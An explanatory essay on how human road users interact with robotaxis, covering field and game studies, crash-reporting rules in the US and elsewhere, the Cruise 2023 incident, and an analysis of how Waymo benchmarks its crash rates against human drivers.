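Carmakers including Mercedes and Volvo have worried that other road users would "bully" cars that looked automated. In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues found little sign of this in 22 hours of video of driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Pedestrians and cyclists generally left the shuttles as much room as they could. Riskier behaviour was more common where the road was narrow, and cyclists in particular rode close beside a shuttle instead of waiting for it to pass.

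In *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (2021), Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau recorded road users in Norway overtaking shuttles dangerously or not giving way to them. The shuttles also stopped abruptly and unexpectedly. A driver who overtakes one may just be impatient, and would perhaps do the same to a human driver who kept stopping.

A Dutch field test separated people's beliefs about automated cars from the way the cars drive. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 people encounter a car that a professional driver drove the same way every time. In some runs it carried a fake lidar sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. As the car approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand to mark the last moment they would pull out in front of it. They accepted smaller gaps when they thought the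 car was automated, and even smaller ones if they had heard good things about its behaviour. Since the driving was the same, the difference must have come from what participants believed, although they were only lowering a hand, which is much less risky than pulling out.

Drivers differ in how much they trust automated cars. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field test with ten drivers in which those who trusted automated cars followed them more closely, those who distrusted them stayed further back, and the rest drove as usual. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a review, describes an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in doing so. Survey answers may overstate the risks people would take on the road.

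The closest thing to large-scale evidence comes from Alhuraish and colleagues, who found that drivers cut in closer in front of Waymo cars. But they point out that Waymo cars leave longer gaps ahead, which may create the space for these manoeuvres. Their recordings show only the cars' movements, so they can't explain why the drivers cut in. The researchers ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour a little to make them harder to exploit. That would be a milder version of the remedy Soni and Fox tested, and it would make the cars harder for everyone else to predict.

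People who rely on a robotaxi to stop may be wrong to do so. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* assumes that a robotaxi "will always yield", and opens with an imagined man strolling in front of one in Phoenix. But *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in a single week the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo explained in part that a car may not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. The safety researcher Phil Koopman replied that the cars should stop anyway, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

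Waymo has also made its cars more assertive, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). A pedestrian who learned to step out in front of the older, more timid cars may do the same with a car that no longer waits for her. She and the car then both go, which is the same conflict as the one between the Pittsburgh driver and the visitor.

### Teaching software who should go first

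To avoid both problems, a car must go if the other road user is going to wait, and otherwise wait. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how people manage this. Two players at keyboards controlled a pedestrian and a vehicle on straight paths that crossed, and could change only their speed. Each began with 50 points and lost some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained 50 points. If they collided, both lost all their points, and then the vehicle's player lost a further 100 and the pedestrian's player a further 150. Pairs drawn from 96 people played 3,456 rounds.

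Yang and colleagues compared high-scoring rounds with low-scoring ones and identified three principles. The first, outcome predictability, means that both players can tell early who will go first. The researchers trained a neural network on the recorded rounds to estimate, at each moment, the probability that the pedestrian would go first, the vehicle would go first or the two would collide. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when the outcome is uncertain. Three equally likely outcomes give 1.58 bits, while probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.16. Entropy fell quickly in the best rounds, but in rounds that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.

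The second principle, value alignment, means that one player presses on while the other gives way. The researchers used each player's speed and progress to calculate an angle from 0° (purely selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). In good rounds, the two angles added up to about 90°. A lower total meant both players were pushing ahead, and a higher total meant both were holding back. The third principle, advantage awareness, means that the player who is closer, faster or has less to lose from a collision goes first.

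The researchers then wrote these three principles into instructions for five language models. At 6,924 moments in the recorded rounds, a model took over from one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. Given only a description of the game, four of the five models had a higher estimated chance of collision than people. GPT-5.4-Mini had a lower chance but went first less often than people. Telling the models to put safety first reduced collisions but made them too hesitant. With the three principles, no model had a higher estimated chance of collision than people, and only GPT-5.4-Mini still went first less often.

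Language models respond too slowly to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices and had 24 new people play with them. With the three principles, the network and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as with the plain description, and 43% more than pairs of people. The human partners also scored more with this version than with any other. But it beat the safety-first version by only 12%. Most of the nearly fourfold gain probably came from avoiding heavily penalized collisions, which a simple instruction to be careful had already achieved.

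Advantage awareness mattered most when a network played against a copy of itself. Without it, two identical networks had no good way to take different roles and scored worse. Two robotaxis running the same software could have this problem at a junction. Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate people directly. The network trained only on the best human rounds did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

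The study measured what players did, not what they thought others ought to do, so it uses "norms" more loosely than Bicchieri does. It also didn't pair players from places with different habits, so it can't show whether the three principles would help a Pittsburgh driver and a visitor. In the game, the vehicle has a claim to go first because it loses less in a collision. On a real street, this would mean a car could keep going because the pedestrian would be the one hurt, even at a crossing where the law requires the car to stop.

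The 24 players did not know they were facing software, so they had no reason to test whether it would always back down. Passers-by can recognize an autonomous car by the sensor on its roof and test it in this way. The gains might therefore shrink once people learned how the software behaved.

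## What developers must report and what they choose to publish

The public record of how automated cars interact with human drivers consists of crash reports that companies must file with regulators and safety material that they publish voluntarily. A minor crash shows how the mandatory reporting works. Suppose that on 20 March a robotaxi stops fully at a stop sign, and the driver behind, who expected it to roll through, runs into it at walking pace. Nobody needs hospital treatment, both cars drive away, and the robotaxi needs a new bumper costing $1,500.

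### From the street to the federal record

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order (SGO), which it issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers any crash on a public road in which the driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand. It applies only to the carmakers, developers and operators that NHTSA names. There were 106 of these in May 2026, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in which NHTSA explained why it was keeping the order unchanged.

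Whether a company must report a crash, and how quickly, depends on the outcome. The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news story or an insurance claim, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts.

| Outcome of the crash | Deadline for an automated driving system |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five calendar days after notice |
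| None of these, but property damage probably over $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report |

The company in the example therefore has until 15 April to fill in NHTSA's online form. The agency publishes the reports as a spreadsheet every month. Until mid-2025, each release covered reports received up to the middle of the previous month, according to the change log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*. On that schedule, the crash would become public in mid-May, eight weeks after it happened.

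The public version of a crash report omits the day of the crash and the last six characters of the car's identification number. A company can also claim that three answers are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its set conditions, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. It must mark the words in the narrative it wants withheld and give reasons. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives in its robotaxi reports, so readers could not learn from them how the crashes happened.

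### The $1,000 threshold

Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash involving a car with an automated driving system if the only harm is a bumper that costs $700 to fix. An injury that needs no hospital treatment also no longer requires a report by itself. Before the change, any injury or property damage was enough, as Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains.

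NHTSA did this to filter out many of the incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, because it had found that reports of minor damage seldom gave it anything to act on. It accepts that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but notes that it still receives reports of the more severe cases and can also use complaints and news coverage.

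That is a reasonable way to look for defects, since one dented bumper is weak evidence about a car's design, but it works less well for detecting a mismatch in driving habits. A driver who hits a robotaxi because it stopped or hesitated unexpectedly is often moving slowly, so these crashes are among the most likely to fall below the threshold, and a pattern would appear only across a large number of them. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, expressed concern about the loss of previously required reports and said the new version did not do enough about companies that underreport.

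The extra paperwork would be modest. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare and that all reporting under the order takes 19,208 hours a year. A thousand more reports of low-damage crashes would add about a tenth to that. The threshold also makes it harder to compare crashes over time, because a fall in reported rear-end crashes after June 2025 could mean that companies no longer have to report the smallest ones.

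### What the form leaves out

The form has no field for whether the automated car did something that other drivers would not have expected. The company records what its car was doing just before the crash, but it can enter "stopped" both for a robotaxi that stopped for a red light and for one that stopped halfway through a turn for no visible reason. Only the narrative, which the company writes, can show the difference. Researchers who sort these narratives into categories therefore rely on the company's account of events.

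The form is better at recording who was in control. Companies have had to state whether a person in the car or a remote operator had any part in the driving. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla filed four more reports in mid-2026 and classified one as a remote operator collision.

Several groups, including state transportation departments and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked for more detail when NHTSA invited comments on the order in 2026. The agency declined to require signal timing or real-time congestion data. After a crash behind a robotaxi that stopped for a yellow light, signal timing would show whether the robotaxi could easily have gone through. NHTSA also declined to add near misses, in which a driver brakes in time to avoid a collision, citing the extra burden. Companies can include such details in the narrative, and investigators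 can ask for them later.

Companies also do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The form used until June 2025 included the odometer reading of the car that crashed, but not the mileage of cars that had not crashed. A company that reports 40 rear-end crashes has a lower crash rate than one that reports 10 if it drove ten times as far, but the federal spreadsheet lacks the mileage needed to check. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the order for comparing companies.

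The agency also rejected calls for independent verification, saying it would delay reports, which the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. It checks police reports, news coverage and complaints for crashes that companies failed to report, and investigates some cases itself.

The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In June 2026, however, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme that would have given it more information about participating companies' systems, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported.

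### Crashes the automated car never touched

An induced crash is a crash between other road users that an automated car helped cause without being touched. For example, a robotaxi might brake for a yellow light, and the car behind it might just manage to stop but then be hit by a third car.

The federal order covers this case. Under its definition, an automated car is involved in a crash if its steering, braking, acceleration or other driving contributed to somebody else's collision, or if anyone alleges that it did. The company must report within five days if an airbag deploys in either of the other cars or if one needs a tow, and by the middle of the next month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

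The crash may still go unreported. The company first has to learn of it. If the impact happened out of view of the robotaxi's sensors, the company depends on the other drivers, who may exchange insurance details without thinking of the car that stopped in front of them. If nobody alleges that the robotaxi contributed, the company must also decide for itself whether it did. NHTSA says it wrote the definition to spare companies such subjective judgements, but a company has little reason to work out whether its car's lawful stop contributed to somebody else's crash.

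The $1,000 threshold removes more of these cases. Below it, the company must report only if its own car struck something or was the only vehicle in the crash, and neither is true of an induced crash. So if a driver swerves around a hesitating robotaxi and scrapes a parked car, the crash may not appear in the federal data, even if she complains to the company the same day.

### What California adds

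Some of these gaps are smaller in California. Under the state's earlier rules, a company testing automated cars had ten days to report any collision that caused injury or property damage, on a form called OL 316. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* applied when a test vehicle was "in any manner involved" in a collision that originated from its operation, which was broad enough to include some crashes without contact. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posted the completed forms online, and many academic studies used them.

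California's DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers cars in public service, requires companies to send the state the full federal crash report by the federal deadlines. If the federal government rescinds its reporting order, the June 2025 requirements will continue to apply in California. NHTSA cannot pass confidential business information to state governments, but the DMV now gets it directly from the companies. This does not make the report's narrative public.

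California uses the federal crash report and its reporting threshold, so a crash that causes only $700 of bumper damage is missing from both state and federal data. But California also requires companies to report every quarter how many miles each robotaxi drove in automated mode, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates. The companies must also report quarterly on cars that became immobilised. Inside Global Tech notes that the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, remain in force.

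The DMV can ask for video of a crash and for plots of the car's speed, braking and distance to other vehicles over the 30 seconds before it. If DMV staff had a reason to ask, these records would let them see whether the car stopped oddly.

The state has also changed what developers must report about testing. It used to require reports of disengagements, when a car left automated mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The replacement covers only system failures, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. A car that waits too long at a gap is working as designed, so this is not a system failure. The old rule would have required a report if a test driver took over because the traffic behind was getting impatient.

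Another new requirement may partly make up for this. A company applying to put cars into public service must list the braking events from the previous 12 months of testing, which is the closest either set of rules comes to requiring a record of near misses. The rules for cars already in public service don't separately require companies to keep reporting such events.

Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. An officer has no grounds to issue a notice if a robotaxi confuses other drivers at a four-way stop without breaking any law, but the DMV can still ask the company for information after a credible report from the public.

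### Reporting duties in Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details of reporting to later regulations, but requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish an annual report. It also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. An inspector could therefore conclude that a lawful stop helped to cause a crash, a finding that neither the American form nor a court's ruling on fault is designed to record. Companies that withhold safety information or give false information can face criminal charges.

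China's national road-test rules, issued in 2021, give companies 24 hours to report a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. The deadline is shorter than the American one, but this requirement would not cover a minor rear-end crash.

### How Cruise left out the dragging

The most serious known failure of this kind of reporting began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

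Cruise told journalists about the human driver and about its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. Its staff knew by the next morning and did not correct the account. In meetings with regulators that day, they relied on video of the crash to show what had happened, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The firm found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video in some of these meetings. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full recording ten days after its meeting with Cruise.

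Cruise's initial written report and its later update also failed to mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the version of the order that applied at the time. NHTSA had amended it that spring to allow five days for less serious crashes, but the most serious ones still required a report within a day and an update within ten.

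The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which probably mattered much less to the company than losing its permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

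The case gives some support to NHTSA's view that it can do without routine verification, because the truth came out within weeks. But this was a severe crash on a busy street, captured on video, and several agencies were asking questions. A company that left a car's awkward stop out of its account of a dented bumper would not face that scrutiny. A better form might not have helped either, because Cruise left the most important fact out of the free-text account, where the company decides what is relevant.

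California's current rules allow the DMV to suspend a permit if any submission contains incorrect or misleading information. Under the federal order, a company that fails to report fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What companies publish voluntarily

In September 2017 NHTSA asked developers to publish safety self-assessments covering a dozen topics. It required no particular format and did not approve the assessments. Waymo published the first one that October and issued further editions up to 2021.

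In these documents, developers told other drivers what kind of car to expect. Waymo said that its software drove defensively, for instance by staying out of blind spots and leaving extra room for cyclists. It also said that it was refining the cars' movements to make them natural and predictable for other road users. To show competence, it listed the driving skills it tested, including 28 that NHTSA had recommended and 19 that Waymo had added. It did not offer any measure of how predictable other people found its cars, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the refinements had worked.

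Waymo's later publications are easier to check. In 2020 it described every contact between its Phoenix cars and other road users over a 20-month period, as well as contacts that simulations predicted would have happened if a safety driver had not intervened. In 2023 it explained its approach to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024 it opened an online data hub that compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. The hub provides the mileage missing from the federal spreadsheet and the identifiers of federal crash reports, so outsiders can match the two sets of records. It uses human drivers mainly as a benchmark, and Waymo covers what those drivers expect of its cars in separate research papers.

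Other developers have published different things, and few of them can be compared directly.

| Company | Main safety publications | How human drivers appear in them |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox | Safety reports in 2018 and 2021; public explanations of recalls | As people the car can signal to with lights and directional sound |
| Tesla | Regular figures for miles driven per crash with driver assistance on | As the average to beat |
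| Aurora (driverless trucks) | A safety case framework in 2021; a driverless safety report in 2025 | As traffic that a proficient truck must handle |
| Baidu | A safety report in 2018; occasional headline figures, such as about 10 million km per airbag deployment | As a comparison for crash or insurance-claim rates |

Tesla's figures show why the definitions matter. Tesla counts a crash if driver assistance was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Its main series covers cars with a human at the wheel and counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, so it is very weak evidence of how a driverless Tesla interacts with the traffic around it. Baidu's airbag figure is similarly limited because a driver who bumps a hesitating robotaxi at walking pace will not set off an airbag.

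Zoox gave one of the more informative accounts of an encounter with a human driver when it had to explain a recall. In April 2025, the software in one of its Las Vegas robotaxis predicted that an approaching car would pull out in front, and the robotaxi moved over to make room. The other driver stopped instead, and the two cars collided. The software's empirical expectation was wrong, and Zoox said publicly that it had mispredicted the other car's movement.

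Safety cases could in principle cover such failures before they happen. California now requires applicants to describe theirs, and has dropped an earlier rule that they submit any self-assessment they had made public. A safety case must address, among other things, the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards from a system that is working as designed. A lawful stop that surprises the driver behind fits that description well. But the DMV asks applicants only to explain how the evidence supports the case, because it accepts that the evidence itself may be too technical and voluminous to submit. The company also chooses which standards and methods to apply.

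## What Waymo's crash data say about encounters with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates on its data hub that the cars had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury, and 95% fewer causing a serious or fatal injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

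Waymo includes crashes in these figures regardless of who was at fault. This makes them more useful for studying local norms than a count of only the crashes its cars were at fault for, which would omit most crashes in which a driver hit a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly. Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires an estimate of how often humans would have crashed, and much of the possible error comes from that estimate.

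### From a crash count to a rate

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of its cars that crashed by the total miles its fleet drove. The hub's totals imply about 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles would give about 1,024 crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's total is 841 crashes, or 82%, lower. For serious injuries, the totals imply about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58.

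Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

Crash rates also differ within a county, and robotaxis spend more time in dense districts than most drivers do. Suppose local drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 8 downtown, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.6. A robotaxi fleet that drove exactly like them but split its miles equally between the two areas would average 5, and would look almost twice as dangerous as the local drivers.

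To correct for this, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. Waymo (2025) reports in the hub's release notes that introducing this method in October 2024 raised the benchmark for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. If the effect is still that large, today's 82% reduction would be about 77% without the weighting.

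The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the available figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

### Correcting for unreported crashes

Waymo says its sensors detect almost every contact, while human drivers often don't call the police after a crash. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Police records would then contain 68 of every 100, so the human figure has to be multiplied by 100/68, or about 1.47, to include the unreported crashes.

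Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Removing the location adjustment as well would lower the reduction to about 66%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. But the correction can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo doesn't make one for serious injuries or airbags, and its cars were still in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

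### Counting crashes or counting vehicles

Waymo illustrates a common error in comparing crash rates with two human drivers who each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. An automated car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has the same record as either driver. Comparing its one crash per 100 miles with the figure of 0.5 makes it wrongly appear to crash twice as often.

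In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crashed, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. A fleet that matched human drivers exactly would look nearly 80% worse than them if its rate were compared with 1.9.

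*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found this mistake in several earlier studies that used ready-made national totals. Researchers can avoid it by counting vehicles in the original police data.

### How much could be chance

A fleet with a constant level of risk will still have more crashes in some periods than in others. Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, to estimate how much of this variation could be due to chance. If the true average is λ crashes per period, the probability of exactly k crashes is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, and the count typically varies by about √λ.

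For 183 injury crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 157 to 212, or 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. For three serious crashes, it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which is proportionally much wider, but even the upper end is far below the expected 58. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for either result. The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong correction for unreported crashes.

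### The RAVE checklist

Because these choices affect the result so much, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) wrote *RAVE Checklist*, which contains 15 recommendations for such studies. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The work began at a two-day meeting in January 2024, and the 15 co-authors included four people from Waymo, two from Cruise, and researchers from universities, insurers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

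The checklist requires researchers to account for differences in how crashes of automated and human-driven cars are reported, and to use the same units for both. It also recommends matching the places and conditions in which they drive. Where a bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption less favourable to the automated car. In an earlier Waymo study, for example, the researchers counted a crash as police-reported if the company had answered "unknown" when asked whether police were investigating. They also found that 48% of the reported crashes had changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Including these slight contacts roughly doubles the rate of minor crashes.

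Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which Tesla reports. Suppose one automated car averages 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both cars travel 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

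The checklist also warns against applying findings about minor crashes to severe ones. Findings about severe crashes may not apply to minor ones either. For example, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes shows very little about how often drivers bump a hesitating robotaxi.

Two studies could follow the checklist and still get different results, because it does not prescribe data or methods. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cautions that dividing crashes by mileage is not enough. A reliable comparison also needs a sound benchmark that matches the places and conditions in which the automated cars drive.

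### Injury crashes by type

Waymo also divides the injury crashes by type. The shares in the table come from adding up the types listed.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Share of human total | Share of Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 41% | 9% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 17% | 53% |
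| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 7% | 1% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 7% | 5% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 6% | 14% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 2% | 2% |
| Total of listed types | 989 | 167 | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The totals are slightly lower than the 1,024 and 183 implied by the headline figures, probably because the list has no separate entries for head-on and reversing crashes.

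Intersections are where drivers most often have to settle who goes first, so a car that misread local habits might do badly there. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars don't often injure people by mishandling such encounters, but weaker evidence that they understand local habits. A car that waits whenever it is unsure would also avoid most of these crashes, though it would delay and perhaps confuse the drivers around it.

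Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction from the human benchmark. Waymo has about half as many per million miles, 0.32 against 0.62. The 95% interval for its 88 crashes is about 71 to 108, well below the 169 expected at the benchmark rate. But these crashes make up 53% of Waymo's listed injury crashes and only 17% of the benchmark's, so someone who read only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that robotaxis have them three times as often as people do. Waymo's share is higher because its crashes of all other types together are 90% below the benchmark, 79 against 820. With the same reduction in front-to-rear crashes, there would have been about 16 of them.

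The rear-end category combines crashes in which a Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car from behind. An automated car that constantly monitors the road can prevent most crashes of the first kind. It has much less control over the second kind, which would include crashes in which a Waymo car surprised the driver behind it.

An outside study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), gives a rough idea of how often driverless cars hit other vehicles rather than being hit. It compares driverless cars' crashes with police-reported human ones from 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars were the striking vehicle only 0.12 times as often as the struck one. For human drivers the ratio was 1, as expected when both vehicles in a crash are counted.

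If that ratio applied to Waymo's 88 crashes, its cars would have been the striking vehicle in about 10 and the struck vehicle in about 78. Splitting the benchmark's 169 crashes evenly gives about 85 of each. The 48% reduction could therefore come mostly from Waymo's cars hitting other vehicles less often, with almost no change in how often they get hit from behind. This is only a rough calculation, because Jang's crashes come from several companies and an earlier period, and differ somewhat in severity.

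Jang's study also provides a partial check on the rest of the table. It compares shares of crashes, which don't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports, although Waymo still accounts for most of the driverless crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. Both findings fit Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they can't confirm the rates.

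### The earlier papers

Waymo's first detailed crash data already showed other drivers hitting its cars from behind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) described 47 contacts from 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all driven with a trained operator behind the wheel. Of these contacts, 18 actually happened and 29 were simulated.

For the simulated contacts, Waymo reran its software from the moment the operator took over. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's, a model of human behaviour estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. In one hypothetical case, the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never has to brake, so the model has to estimate how she would have responded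 if the software had stayed in control.

The model gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers' responses vary. The prediction therefore depended on the response time Waymo assumed for the driver behind, an assumption that matters most when the car slows unexpectedly.

In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The Waymo car had stopped in eight of these, was travelling more slowly than the other vehicle in four and was slowing down in two. Schwall and colleagues attribute nearly all 47 contacts to traffic violations or other errors by human road users, which addresses who was at fault better than what caused the contacts.

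Waymo's later paper on its first million rider-only miles reported 20 contacts. Many contacts are too slight to injure anyone, so this figure can't be compared with a benchmark for injury crashes. A million miles is also too short a distance for a reliable comparison of injury crashes. At today's benchmark, human drivers would average 3.77 injury crashes over that distance. By the Poisson formula, drivers with that average would have one or none about 11% of the time.

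*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.14 million miles. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 2.78, an 85% reduction. That amounted to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. By March 2026 the total was over 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 82% for injury crashes and 94% for serious ones.

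The reduction has stayed stable partly because Waymo's hub pools all of its rider-only miles, so a change in driving style, such as the cars' recent assertiveness, takes a long time to show up. Even if the injury rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

Waymo decides which outcomes to display and how to calculate the benchmark. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the hub's main display, explaining that California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. Kusano and colleagues had found a 57% reduction in police-reported crashes, much smaller than the 85% reduction for injuries. The main display now shows outcomes on which Waymo does better, although readers can still download the police-reported results.

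That September, Waymo also announced that it would stop using human benchmarks to compare crashes involving any property damage, because none has an equivalent of the new $1,000 reporting threshold. Both decisions are reasonable, but they leave less information about minor crashes.

Waymo replies that outsiders can repeat its calculations and that it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, its researchers acknowledge that the people doing a study can bias it. They recommend independent oversight and publishing benchmarks before a fleet has driven far, so that a company can't later choose one that makes its results look better.

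In October 2024, partly in response to questions from Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, Waymo began counting crashes in which somebody alleged an injury of unknown severity, which added four crashes to its figures. According to Jang, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own comparison found a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes.

Jang also notes that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in the study involved an empty car, which explained about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash caused an injury. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. There were 34 front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, 41% fewer than the expected 57, which is close to the 48% reduction for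 injuries. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain much of the reduction in injuries, though a crash that sets off an airbag is usually more severe than one that causes only a sore neck.

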